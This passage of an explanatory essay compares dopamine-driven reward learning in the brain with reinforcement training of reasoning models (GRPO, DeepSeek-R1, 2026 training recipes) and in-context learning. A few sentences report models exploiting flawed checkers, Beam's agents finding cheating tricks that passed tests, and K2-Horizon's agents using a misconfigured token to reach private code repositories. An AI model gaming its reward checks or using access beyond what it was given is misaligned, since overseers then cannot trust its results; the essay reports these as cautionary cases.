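Most of these participants were young or middle-aged. In older people, the clearest change is in the teaching signal, which is the brain's response to prediction errors (differences between the reward received and the reward expected). Samanez-Larkin, Worthy and colleagues (2014), in *Adult age differences in frontostriatal representation of prediction error*, found that younger and older adults differed in this response but not in their response to the reward itself. Older adults' brains seem to register prediction errors less well, and a weaker error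 signal would mean they learn less from each success.

Age affects some kinds of learning more than others. *Motivational Influences on Performance Monitoring and Cognitive Control Across the Adult Lifespan* describes an experiment in which older adults learned less than younger ones when they could win something, but about as much when they could avoid a loss. The prefrontal cortex may contribute to the difficulty as well as the striatum. In *Attenuation of dopamine-modulated prefrontal value signals underlies probabilistic reward learning deficits*, young and older adults chose repeatedly between two options whose chances of paying out kept drifting. The young adults earned more, and the paper traces the older group's difficulty to weaker value signals in the prefrontal cortex.

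Some of this loss may be reversible. Chowdhury and colleagues (2013) gave healthy older adults levodopa, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine. In some of them, but not all, it restored a normal prediction-error signal in the striatum and raised learning to the level of young adults. The result suggests that at least some older brains can still learn from the signal but don't produce enough of it. However, *Levodopa does not affect expression of reinforcement learning in older adults* reports that the drug made no difference in a separate phase without feedback, when people could only use what they had already learned. This is consistent with dopamine's role as a teaching signal in the PBWM model.

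These studies compare people of different ages at a single point in time, so differences in health, education or familiarity with computer tasks could explain part of the gap between age groups. They are reasonable evidence that learning from reward weakens with age and good evidence that it continues.

### Practice that makes a skill worse

Parkinson's disease destroys many of the cells that supply the striatum with dopamine. This makes moving difficult, perhaps because the brain needs dopamine at the moment of movement. In *A Role for Dopamine-Mediated Learning in the Pathophysiology and Treatment of Parkinson's Disease*, Beeler, Frank and colleagues (2012) suspected that the brain also learns the wrong thing when dopamine is missing.

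Researchers trained mice for 12 days to stay on a rotating rod, with five trials a day, and then gave them a drug that blocked one of two types of dopamine receptor. Blocking D1 receptors, which are on the Go cells, made mice fall off sooner right away, but they got no worse over the following days and were back to normal at their first session without the drug. Blocking D2 receptors, which are on the NoGo cells, also made mice fall off sooner, but these mice kept getting worse from session to session. They were still impaired three days after the last dose and took several more sessions to improve.

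In another experiment, Beeler and colleagues blocked both receptors while mice were learning the task for the first time. When these mice later tried again without drugs, they improved only gradually over ten days, whereas untrained mice reach their best within a day or two. Mice that had received the same doses but stayed in their cages learned normally, so the harm came from practising while dopamine was blocked. It was also specific to what the mice had practised, since those that had trained on the rod while drugged could use a treadmill as well as untrained mice.

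The researchers propose that dopamine normally restrains NoGo cells through their D2 receptors, so blocking those receptors makes the cells too active, and each attempt then strengthens NoGo synapses as if it had gone badly. They found that blocking D2 receptors did strengthen synapses on NoGo cells, which supports the half of the theory that Yagishita and colleagues' experiment on single synapses had not tested. *Learning critically drives parkinsonian motor deficits through imbalanced striatal pathway recruitment* (2023) found a similar pattern in mice that had lost dopamine, whose performance gradually declined with exposure to the task.

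The groups were small (six mice each in the 12-day comparison), and balancing on a rod is very different from thinking. But the results show that learning in the striatum can continue after a skill is established, and can make that skill worse. If gating of thoughts works the same way, a well-learned habit of mind would need a reasonably accurate dopamine signal to keep from deteriorating.

### When the cortex takes over

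Other skills seem to become independent of the striatum. Hélie, Ell and Ashby (2014) argue in *Learning robust cortico-cortical associations with the basal ganglia* that one of the main jobs of the basal ganglia is to train the cortex. At first, the basal ganglia find the right response by trial and error and activate the part of the frontal cortex that produces it, shortly after cells further back in the cortex have responded to the situation. Because the two areas are repeatedly active together, a direct path gradually forms between them. Once this path is strong enough, the response no longer needs the basal ganglia.

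This division of labour makes sense because dopamine lasts longer in the frontal cortex than in the striatum. In the striatum, a transporter molecule quickly clears it away, so a burst can reinforce one particular response. The frontal cortex has few of these transporters. In one experiment, a single food pellet raised dopamine in a hungry rat's prefrontal cortex for about half an hour, during which the rat could do many things, both useful and useless. Dopamine there can't easily reinforce only the response that earned the reward. According to the theory, the cortex instead learns whatever the basal ganglia make it repeat.

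Hélie and colleagues draw on evidence from several species:

- When rats learned to press a lever at a tone, many striatal cells fired just before the press in the fourth session. In the next two sessions, they fired only after it, which is too late to have caused it. Later they stopped responding.
- After a year of training on rules, monkeys had cells in the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, that responded about 80 milliseconds before cells in the striatum.
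- People practised sorting images into categories for more than 10,000 trials. Early on, activity in the striatum predicted how well they did, but by the end only activity in the cortex did.
- People with Parkinson's disease have trouble learning new skills but are relatively normal at producing automatic ones.

Something similar could happen with thoughts. Hélie and colleagues suggest that after enough practice, a familiar situation might bring the right item into working memory with little help from the basal ganglia, though they say this needs a direct test. They also cite evidence that using an automatic skill in a new context involves the basal ganglia again.

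The main rival theory says that control moves from one part of the striatum to another and stays there. The best evidence for it comes from studies of habits, in which researchers make a food reward less attractive and see whether a rat still works for it. A moderately trained rat presses the lever less, but after very long training it tends to carry on. Rats with damage to the sensorimotor striatum, the part most closely linked to movement, keep adjusting to the value of the food even after very long training, which suggests that the striatum is necessary for forming the habit. Hélie and colleagues reply that automatic behaviour survives even when researchers disconnect the striatum from the motor cortex, so the striatum can't be carrying it out. Both could be right if the striatum builds the habit and the cortex later runs it. Hélie and colleagues concede that most of the experiments they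 review were not designed to test their theory and that other explanations might fit all the results.

Blocking dopamine receptors in the mice on the rod damaged a skill they had already learned, which seems to conflict with this account. But the mice had only 60 trials (five a day for 12 days), compared with more than 10,000 in the human sorting study, so the skill may not yet have moved to the cortex. Another possibility is that balancing always depends on the striatum.

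On either theory, old habits respond slowly to new rewards. An experienced driver therefore won't forget how to brake after one bad day, but people can also keep thinking in a way that no longer helps them.

### Worry and rumination as learned habits

A gate that keeps learning can also learn bad habits. Hitchcock and Frank review many clinical theories that treat worry and rumination (going over the same troubles repeatedly) as mental behaviour that continues because it is rewarded. The reward need not be pleasant. Worry may replace a frightening mental image with words, or make a bad event less upsetting if it happens. Rumination may give people a reason to put off what they had committed to do.

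The prediction error helps explain how this could work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone expects to feel −5 while waiting for exam results, and worrying raises this to −3. The prediction error is −3 − (−5) = +2, so worrying becomes more likely next time, even though the person feels bad throughout. The harms, such as a lost evening or a poor night's sleep, come hours later, long after the synapse's trace of the decision has disappeared.

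In a separate theory, Hitchcock and Frank describe rumination as problem-solving that has gone wrong. It may start with a broad, negative idea such as "I am socially incompetent". The person then works through particular awkward moments, switching from one to another. If this feels like progress, it can reinforce both the individual steps and the idea that started them. Their experiments suggest that a better habit, which would have to compete with this one, would be hard to learn.

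The evidence for this account is thin. Participants in those experiments also filled in questionnaires about repetitive negative thinking, and the researchers found no significant link between their scores and how quickly the values of mental actions faded. Adding and subtracting are also emotionally neutral, unlike worrying about one's health. The account is consistent with the assumption behind several behavioural therapies, which try to replace an unhelpful mental habit with one that serves the same purpose with less harm. Researchers still don't know whether the striatum learns worry from relief. Hitchcock and Frank add that some of these habits may have become automatic, in which case the patient's difficulty would be that the learning is too firmly established.

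### A graded answer

People very likely keep learning from reward for as long as they live, though more weakly in old age and badly when the dopamine system fails. There is good evidence that people up to the age of 65 can learn in this way which mental operations to use, at least for simple tasks over an hour or so. It is less certain that the change happens in the striatal gate, and no one has tracked the same person's gating over decades. The learning is probably fastest for new problems and slowest for well-practised ways of thinking that the cortex can run by itself. An adult brain is therefore better described as learning all the time in some circuits than in all of them.

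## How reasoning models are reinforced in batches and then fixed

Reasoning models, by contrast, learn from reward mostly before release. The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced by *Tulu 3* (2024). "Verifiable" means an automatic check can score each attempt, for example by comparing the model's numerical answer with the known one or by running its code against tests.

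### One training step

Suppose a small model is learning to solve the student's problem, the sum of the first hundred odd numbers, and usually gets it wrong.

1. The training program draws a batch of tasks, including this one.
2. The model makes a group of attempts at each task, say 16. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the attempts differ. Some try small cases and others start adding.
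3. A checker gives an attempt 1 if the final answer is 10,000 and 0 if it isn't. It ignores the reasoning.
4. The algorithm compares each score with the average for its group. The difference is the attempt's advantage.
5. The algorithm changes the weights so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more probable and those in below-average attempts become less probable.
6. The program copies the new weights to the machines that generate attempts, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls a "hidden stage" of the loop, and draws the next batch.

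From time to time, the developer saves a checkpoint and tests it on tasks that were not in the training data. Eventually one checkpoint becomes the released model.

### The GRPO objective

The best-known algorithm for steps 4 and 5 is GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO, trains a separate network to predict rewards, and this network is typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO saves that expense by using the group's average score as the expected reward. It changes the weights to increase this quantity:

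J = average over tasks of (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ { min[ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ] − βDᵢₜ }

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | The number of attempts in a group |
| Σᵢ, Σₜ | Sums over the attempts *i* in the group and the tokens *t* in each attempt |
| Lᵢ | The length of attempt *i* in tokens |
| Aᵢ | The advantage: the attempt's score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation |
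| ρᵢₜ | The probability ratio: the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it |
| clip | An operation that raises ratios below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers ratios above 1 + ε to 1 + ε |
| ε | The distance a ratio can move from 1 before clipping starts |
| min | The smaller of the two terms in the brackets |
| Dᵢₜ | A penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually an earlier checkpoint. If *x* is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its current probability, D = *x* − log *x* − 1, which is zero when the two are equal |
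| β | The strength of that penalty |

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts reach 10,000. The mean score is 0.25, so a correct attempt is 0.75 above the mean and an incorrect one is 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.73 and −0.58.

The advantages depend on how hard the task is for the model:

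| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of an incorrect attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

As with the reward prediction error, a rare success has a larger effect than a routine one. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from the group because the outcomes don't differ, so many training programs discard such groups.

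The ratio and the clipping matter when the program uses the same attempts for several updates. Suppose ε is 0.2, and the model gave the word "try" a probability of 0.10 when it wrote a successful attempt. At the first update the ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. If later updates raise the probability to 0.12, the ratio reaches 1.2 and this attempt no longer raises it. If the attempt had failed, it would stop lowering the probability at 0.08. Because the program takes the smaller term, a successful attempt can still raise the word's probability if other updates have lowered it. Clipping doesn't guarantee that the probability stays below 0.12, because other attempts change the same weights.

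The DeepSeekMath team made only one update after each round of attempts, so in principle clipping never took effect. *DeepSeek-R1* reports an ε of 10 for one stage, which lets the ratio rise to 11. According to the paper, a low limit blocks learning from many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable. The penalty D is also optional, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that recent large open systems have converged on leaving it out.

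### One advantage for every token

The checker gives one score per attempt, so every token in an attempt shares the same advantage. If a correct attempt contains a false start, some needless checking, and the decision to try small cases, training makes all three more likely.

The algorithm resolves this using the other attempts. Suppose 8 of the 16 attempts try small cases and 3 of them succeed, while only 1 of the 8 that add the numbers directly does. Trying small cases receives a total push of 3 × 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about +2.3, and adding directly receives 1.73 − 7 × 0.58, or about −2.3. The pushes on a useless habit roughly cancel out if it is equally common in successes and failures. Chance can easily make such a habit look good in a single group, so the method needs many groups.

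DeepSeekMath also tried scoring each step of the reasoning, so that a token's advantage depended only on the scores of its own step and later ones. This assigns credit more precisely, but it needs a second model to judge the steps. The DeepSeek-R1 team avoided such models for reasoning tasks because the model in training can learn to exploit their mistakes.

A GRPO step differs from learning at the striatal gate on all five properties of a learning mechanism:

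| Property | Striatal gate | GRPO step |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reward that differs from what past experience led the brain to expect | A score that differs from those of other attempts at the same task |
| Delay | About a second | Minutes or hours, until the group is complete |
| What changes | Synapses that were active shortly before the dopamine arrived | Most of the model's weights, using every token in the batch |
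| How long it lasts | Until it fades or later rewards change it | Until later training changes it, or for as long as the released version is in use |
| Whose experience it serves | One person's experience serves that person | The model's attempts at training tasks serve all its users |

Brains and models trained with GRPO differ significantly in what triggers reinforcement. Both subtract an expected reward from the actual one, but the brain gets its expectation from memory, whereas GRPO calculates a new one for each group of attempts at a problem. Unlike a student, a model can try the same problem sixteen times without remembering the earlier tries. This gives GRPO a baseline that adjusts for the problem's difficulty, but it also means GRPO can't learn from a single attempt.

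GRPO also has no equivalent of the fading eligibility trace. The first token of an attempt gets as much credit as the last, however late the score arrives, so the delay itself is not a problem. But the algorithm can identify which steps in a long successful attempt earned the reward only by comparing attempts.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to the recipes of 2026

DeepSeek-R1 is the historical public example. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples of human reasoning. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model put its reasoning and answer between the right tags. Over 10,400 steps and about 5.3 million attempts, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. To save time, the program generated 8,192 attempts at once and split them into 16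 batches, updating the weights after each one, so the attempts in the last batch came from weights that were 15 updates old.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages that alternated between supervised training on good examples and reinforcement learning.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) is unusually well documented among that year's recipes. It describes six models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which also released the training code, logs and 380 checkpoints. For the largest model, the team trained five "experts" from the same checkpoint, covering search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions. Each training step used 1,024 or 2,048 attempts, with 8 to 128 per task.

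| Run | Tasks per step | Attempts per task | Attempts per step | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 32 | 16 | 512 | 10,400 |
| K2-Horizon search expert | 64 | 32 | 2,048 | 40 |
| K2-Horizon tool-use expert | 16 | 128 | 2,048 | 100 |

The K2-Horizon runs were probably so short because the starting model had already trained on many examples of agents using tools. The search expert stopped improving after about 20 steps. *Training Large Language Models for Small-Molecule Design with Synthetic Task Scaling* (2026) used a longer run of 500 steps, with 64 tasks and 16 attempts at each.

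The K2-Horizon team also checked whether reinforcement taught the knowledge-work expert anything new. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 73.3 to 89.3 percent, and the share of tasks it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 90.7 to 98.1 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from the model doing more reliably what it could already do sometimes, which fits Song and colleagues' finding that models keep a similar mix of moves after reinforcement. But the model also solved some tasks that it had failed in all 32 attempts before reinforcement.

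Current systems rarely wait for a whole batch to finish before starting the next. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains why in its account of training Beam, a model with 501 billion weights from the developer Reflection. The median attempt took about 12 minutes, but roughly one training step in five included an attempt that had taken more than six hours. Waiting for such slow attempts would have left much of the hardware idle.

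*Miles v0.1* (2026) describes asynchronous training, in which some machines keep generating attempts while others update the weights. New weights can arrive in the middle of an attempt, so an older version of the model may write the beginning and a newer one the end. Some developers limit how many updates old an attempt may be. The limit is one update in *Motif 3* (2026), two in Mellum2 and five in K2-Horizon. Beam had no strict limit, and its tokens were five versions old on average. K2-Horizon corrects for the mismatch between versions by weighting each token by its probability ratio, capped at 2, instead of using the usual clipping.

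Beam's developers generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks, an enormous amount of experience by human standards. But the tasks came from a collection the developers had prepared.

The term "verifiable" has also become looser. For K2-Horizon, another language model judged whether search answers were correct and rated the quality of finished documents. Any checker can be wrong, and training reinforces whatever the checker rewards. At one point, a misconfigured access token let K2-Horizon's agents find solutions in the team's private code repositories. Beam's developers used a judge model to look for cheating in software solutions that had passed their tests, and updated the judge's instructions as Beam found new tricks.

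After reinforcement, the K2-Horizon team merged the five experts by combining their weight changes, which took a few minutes. The merged model beat the experts on several benchmarks, but it scored 19.5 on a banking benchmark where the expert scored 24.0. The team then trained the merged model on demonstrations to fix weaknesses they had found in testing, and evaluated it again before release. Reinforcement had taken 4.7 days, and this final training took 8.6 days.

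### What stays fixed after release

For K2-Horizon's largest model, the released checkpoint takes up 758 gigabytes. Every conversation starts from these same numbers, whatever earlier users have told the model. But much of what surrounds the weights can change:

- The system prompt, a set of standing instructions at the start of the context window. A developer can edit it in an afternoon and change how the model behaves for everyone.
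- Tools. A search engine can give the model news from after its training, for example.
- Memory features, which put saved notes into the context window.
- The checkpoint itself. A developer can replace it with a newer one, sometimes under the same name. Some of the published scores for two of the smaller K2-Horizon models come from later checkpoints, which had brief extra training to stop them from getting stuck in loops.

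Only a replacement checkpoint can carry new learning in its weights, but not every copy with different weights has learned something new. Reflection also offers compressed copies of Beam, in which rounding the weights shrinks the model from 934 to about 274 gibibytes without adding any learning.

Further training is also technically possible, so developers fix the weights by choice. Anyone with enough computing power can keep training an open model such as K2-Horizon, researchers have run GRPO while a model was in use, and Cursor updates its code-completion model every few hours.

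### How a correction might reach the weights

Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong sum and the user writes, "You started from 3 instead of 1. The answer is 10,000, not 10,200." The model can use this correction in its next reply and may save a note. The correction can change the weights only if it becomes part of a later training run.

Whether a user's conversations are used for training depends first on their account and settings. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT is trained on conversations unless the user opts out. By default, OpenAI doesn't use data from its business products or API, though organisations can choose to share some. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lets people on its consumer plans choose whether their chats can be used to improve future models. It doesn't apply to Anthropic's commercial services.

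According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the company doesn't use incognito chats to improve Claude. If a user clicks the thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. But stored data isn't necessarily used for training. Anthropic keeps prompts to its most capable models for 30 days for trust and safety purposes, according to *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*.

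The developer then has to turn the conversation into something a training program can use. It could make the question into a task with 10,000 as the correct answer, or use the corrected reply as an example to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI don't explain in these policies which conversations they select or how they use them. DeepSeek-R1 is a public example of one approach. To train a model that scored helpfulness, DeepSeek used 66,000 pairs of answers, with questions from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data. But DeepSeek's own model judged which answer was better, so a user's question could influence R1 without the user's correction having any effect.

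The last delay is the wait for a new release. The institute released K2-V2 in 2025 and its next model, K2-Horizon, in November 2026, at least ten months later. Large commercial developers often release new versions every few months. Training may take only weeks, but the correction could sit in storage for much longer, and it would be one of a great many examples. If the next version gets the sum right, the user won't be able to tell whether the correction helped.

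### Why developers keep the weights fixed

One model serves many people. Some of their corrections are wrong, and some people would deliberately teach the model bad habits. Even a good correction can cause trouble, because an update that helps with one task can hurt others (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*). New training can also make a model lose old abilities, which is a large problem.

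Test results also apply only to the version tested. Before releasing Beam, Reflection tested the model's ability to help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and outside companies tried to break its safeguards. If the weights changed every hour, these results would soon be out of date. The developer could run quick tests after each update, but thorough ones take too long.

Reinforcement can also go wrong in ways that only become clear later. A mathematics recipe caused the smallest K2-Horizon model's outputs to lose variety and made its performance worse. The team recovered by alternating between mathematics and programming. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer training on them could lead the model to exploit flaws in the scoring. Researchers can go back to an earlier checkpoint during development, but a model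 that learned during use would already have given users bad answers.

Ordinary conversations are also poorly suited to GRPO. A user normally asks a question once and wants one answer, so there is no group of answers to compare it with. Most questions also have no automatic checker. Generating 16 attempts in the background would multiply the computation needed and still leave the problem of scoring them.

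Separate weights for each user would protect users from one another's updates, but full copies would be extremely expensive. A million copies of K2-Horizon's largest model would take up 758 petabytes. Companies also save money by processing many users' requests together with the same weights, which is harder if each user has their own.

LoRA adapters are small sets of added weights that can be trained while the main weights stay fixed, so giving each user an adapter takes much less storage than giving each user a full copy of the model. Mirtaheri and colleagues used adapters of rank 32, which change a large matrix by adding the product of two thin ones, one with 32 columns and the other with 32 rows. For a square matrix with 6,144 rows, the adapter has about 1 percent as many numbers as the matrix itself. Storage is therefore only a weak argument against personal adapters, though it is a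 strong one against full copies. Testing is the bigger obstacle, because a developer with a million personal adapters would have a million slightly different models to evaluate.

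## Learning inside the context window while the weights stay fixed

A model with fixed weights can still adapt during a conversation, because the text in the context window changes the activity inside the network. Given "strawberry → red, banana → yellow, plum →", a language model can usually continue with "purple" without being told the task. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from the contents of the context window rather than from changes to the weights, which is called in-weight learning.

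In-context learning still depends on earlier in-weight learning. A network with random weights can't do anything useful with the fruit examples. Training has to shape the weights so that the network's activity carries the right information from one trial to the next.

### A learning rule stored in the weights

Suppose a developer trains a network on thousands of sessions of a game with two buttons. One button gives a reward on 75 percent of presses and the other on 25 percent. The better button is randomly placed on the left or right at the start of each session, and the network isn't told which it is. At every step, the network receives its last choice and the result. Training can teach the network how to use this history, but not to prefer the left button, since left is worse in half of the sessions. The developer then fixes the weights and starts a new session.

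The ideal way to use the history is easy to calculate. A reward from the left button is three times as likely if left is the better one, so it multiplies the odds in favour of left by three. So does a failure on the right. A failure on the left or a reward from the right divides the odds by three. A well-trained network would come close to these figures:

| Trial | Chance that left is better, given the history | Choice | Result |
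|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Left | Reward |
| 2 | 75% | Left | No reward |
| 3 | 50% | Right | No reward |
| 4 | 75% | Left | Reward |
| 5 | 90% | Left | Reward |
| After the developer clears the context | 50% | | |

A single success moves the estimate from 50 to 75 percent, whereas in the earlier striatal gate example, one success raised the chance of opening from 50 to only 50.7 percent. But the gate would keep its small gain, while the network loses everything it has learned about these buttons once its history is gone. Only the rule of multiplying by three survives, because it is in the weights, and that rule can become outdated. If the buttons changed to 90 and 10 percent, each result should multiply or divide the odds by nine, but a network trained only on the old buttons would probably keep using about three.

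Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) ran a similar experiment with a recurrent network in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. In such a network, the activity at one step feeds into the next, which takes the place of a context window. They trained the network on a series of two-choice problems, each with its own payoff probabilities, and then fixed the weights. On new problems, the network tried both options and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms designed for such problems. It learned faster after training on problems whose two probabilities always added up to one, because a result from either option was then evidence about both.

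### Dopamine as the trainer of a faster learner

Wang and colleagues proposed that the brain works in much the same way. In their theory, the prefrontal cortex forms a recurrent network with the connected parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus. The network receives information about recent actions and rewards. Dopamine signals reward prediction errors and slowly adjusts the network's synapses, including those in the striatum. Because the brain faces many related tasks, these adjustments eventually produce a faster learning process that runs entirely in the network's activity. This is called meta-reinforcement learning because one kind of reinforcement learning creates another.

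The theory gives dopamine a larger role than PBWM does. In PBWM, dopamine trains the gate to select what is worth holding in working memory. Here the network also learns from dopamine when to explore and how much a new result should count. The theories are compatible, because a good gating policy could be part of what the network learns.

In one simulation, a network learned a task in which the payoffs were stable for a while and then changed often. During training, the learning rate for its weights was 0.00005. With the weights fixed, its choices responded to new results as if the learning rate were thousands of times higher, and this effective rate rose further when the payoffs became unstable. People also learn faster in this task when the payoffs become unstable. About 37 percent of the network's units tracked how unstable the payoffs were, although nobody had designed them to.

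The theory could also explain a puzzling observation in monkeys. Only one of two targets gave juice at a time, and occasionally the rewarded target switched. After a monkey discovered that one target had changed, its dopamine cells responded differently to the other target the next time it appeared. Simple trial and error can't explain this, because the monkey had not yet tried that target since the switch. A prefrontal network that has learned that the targets always change together could produce the new expectation. However, Wang and colleagues looked for broad similarities with experiments and didn't fit their model closely to the data, so the simulations show only that the brain could work this way.

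### Blocking plasticity in mice

If the theory is right, blocking synaptic changes in the prefrontal cortex should slow learning in an animal that is still learning a type of task, but an animal that has already mastered it should still adjust from trial to trial despite the block. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested this in a part of the mouse prefrontal cortex that represents the value of choices.

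The mice licked a spout on the left or right for water. On each trial, one spout had a 60 percent chance of receiving water and the other had a 10 percent chance (or 52.5 and 17.5 percent). Any water stayed there until the mouse collected it. The probabilities changed every 60 to 80 trials without warning. Over many sessions, the mice got better at following the recent rewards.

The researchers blocked plasticity by giving cells in the orbitofrontal cortex a protein that inhibits the enzyme CaMKII under blue light. Synapses need CaMKII to grow stronger, but the protein leaves existing connections intact. Five mice had the inhibitor and five littermates had only a fluorescent marker. The light came on for three seconds after every choice, through 30 training sessions. The groups did equally well for the first five days, but after that the mice with the inhibitor chose the better side less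 often and made less use of past rewards. The researchers describe these mice's learning as delayed, so blocking plasticity in this one region didn't stop learning entirely.

In another five mice, the researchers blocked plasticity in every other session once the animals were experts. They detected no change in performance or in how the mice used past rewards. But when they silenced the region's activity on about 13 percent of trials in six expert mice, the influence of past rewards on those choices almost disappeared. It largely returned on the following trials, which suggests that other regions also kept a record of what had happened.

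This is good evidence that synaptic change and ongoing activity do different jobs in the orbitofrontal cortex, but weaker evidence that trial-by-trial learning needs no synaptic change at all. With five mice, the researchers could have missed a small effect, and the inhibitor doesn't block every form of plasticity. Synapses in the striatum could also have changed after every reward. The experiment didn't manipulate dopamine, so it didn't test whether dopamine trains the faster process. *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2022) also found that mice improved from one problem to the next when the problems had the same structure, which is consistent with learning to learn but doesn't identify the mechanism.

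### Both kinds of learning in one transformer

Wang and colleagues fixed their network's weights before testing it, but a brain's synapses can change while the brain is using working memory. In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) studied what happens when a network learns both by changing its weights and by using information in its context window. They used transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and tasks from experiments with people.

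In one task, the learner must learn where coloured animals belong on a five-by-five grid. The colour might determine the column and the animal the row. Participants see 9 of the 25 combinations and must work out the other 16. If a blue elephant belongs in column 3 and a red alligator in row 2, a blue alligator belongs in column 3, row 2. People find this easier when related examples are grouped in blocks. In the original study, 47 of 58 people worked out the system with blocked examples, compared with 36 of 60 when the order was random, or interleaved.

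Russin and colleagues also made a harder version by rotating the grid 45 degrees. Changing either the colour or the animal then changed both coordinates, so there was no simple rule to discover. In another task, the networks sorted items into two categories, again with one version that followed a simple rule and a rotated version that didn't.

The first experiments tested in-weight learning alone. A transformer starting from random weights could learn the examples, but it did better when they were interleaved. When they were blocked, training on the second block overwrote what it had learned from the first. On the animal task, it never generalized to combinations it hadn't seen.

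They then trained transformers on 12,000 versions of each task, all with simple rules and blocked examples, and fixed the weights. Given nine new examples in context, a transformer placed the unseen animals almost perfectly. It did better with blocked examples than interleaved ones, and it failed on the rotated grid. Finally, they let the weights change again while the examples stayed in context.

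| Kind of learning | Tasks with a simple rule | Rotated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| In-weight only | Better when interleaved | Better when interleaved |
| In-context only | Better when blocked | Poor |
| Both | Better when blocked | Better when interleaved |

People show the same overall pattern in the category task, learning better with blocking when there is a simple rule and with interleaving when there isn't. Many psychologists explain this with two separate learning systems. The transformer produced it with one network, because errors determine how much the weights change. In-weight learning therefore nearly stops when in-context learning succeeds and resumes when it fails. With the usual training method, the gradient on the correct answer's score has a size of one minus the probability the network already gives that answer. If the examples in context bring that probability to 98 percent,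 the gradient is 0.02. If they don't help and the probability is 4 percent, the gradient is 0.96, or 48 times as large.

This predicts a trade-off between flexibility and retention, which the researchers tested by interfering with attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer use earlier parts of its context. During learning, they blocked attention to each example with a certain probability, as a rough equivalent of overloading a person's working memory. Networks with more blocking were worse at generalising from a few examples, took longer to learn, and made more errors. But those errors changed their weights, and when the researchers later removed the examples and asked about combinations the networks had studied, the networks with the most blocking remembered the most.

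The trade-off results partly from the design, since only errors could change the weights. The advantage for blocking also came from the training data, which contained only blocked tasks. But two older language models trained on ordinary text, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, showed the same advantage. They could also place unseen animals from nine examples, and they too did poorly on the rotated grid.

### What people keep after relying on working memory

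Michael Frank, who co-developed PBWM, and the psychologist Anne Collins had already studied a similar trade-off in people. In their task, participants learn by trial and error which of three keys is correct for each image. With one or two images in a block, people can keep the answers in working memory. They then expect the reward, so the prediction error is small and should change the synapses very little. With five or six images, working memory can't hold all the answers, and rewards remain more surprising.

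Brain scans support the claim about surprise. Collins and colleagues (2017) found that working memory interferes with the brain's computation of reward prediction errors. In *The neurocognitive role of working memory load* (2023), 56 people did a different learning task, with and without an added memory task. The extra load slowed their learning but strengthened prediction-error signals in the striatum.

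In *Neural Index of Reinforcement Learning Predicts Improved Stimulus–Response Retention*, Rac-Lubashevsky, Cremer and colleagues (2023) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 86 adults as they learned which key to press for each image. Each block contained one to five images, and each image appeared 15 times. Participants then took a surprise test on the same images without feedback. They had learned more slowly in blocks with more images but remembered those answers better. Signs of reinforcement learning in the recordings were stronger in these larger blocks and predicted which answers participants would retain.

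The effect can be small, and an earlier study found a difference of about 5 percentage points between blocks of three and six images. *Age-related differences in prefrontal glutamate are associated with increased working memory decay* (2023) found the same tendency in young and older adults, whose accuracy fell more between learning and testing for blocks of three than for blocks of six. But *From Learning to Retention* reports that larger blocks made memory worse in a related task, and that longer gaps between trials improved retention. It considers a rival theory in which working memory helps people form lasting memories of events. Most of these tests also provide little evidence about what people remember after months or years.

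A more basic disagreement is about what the slow process is. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) reanalysed the mistakes made by 594 people across seven datasets. Someone who learns from prediction errors should avoid a key that has already failed. People did this in small blocks, but in four of the five datasets that included blocks of six, they were no less likely to repeat a mistake than to make a new one. The best model combined working memory with a habit that grows stronger each time a person makes a response, whether or not it is correct. Such a habit would never do better than chance on its own, but it becomes useful when working memory chooses the right key often enough for the habit to copy it.

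If Collins is right, working memory trains the slow process in these tasks, and reward affects that process mostly indirectly. This makes it less clear why overloading working memory would improve retention. The result also weakens the case that these key-pressing tasks measure reward learning in the striatum, though the evidence from single synapses still supports the existence of such learning. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* (2025) further complicates the interpretation because it links dopamine in the striatum to both working memory and the slow process.

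### Rewards in a language model's context

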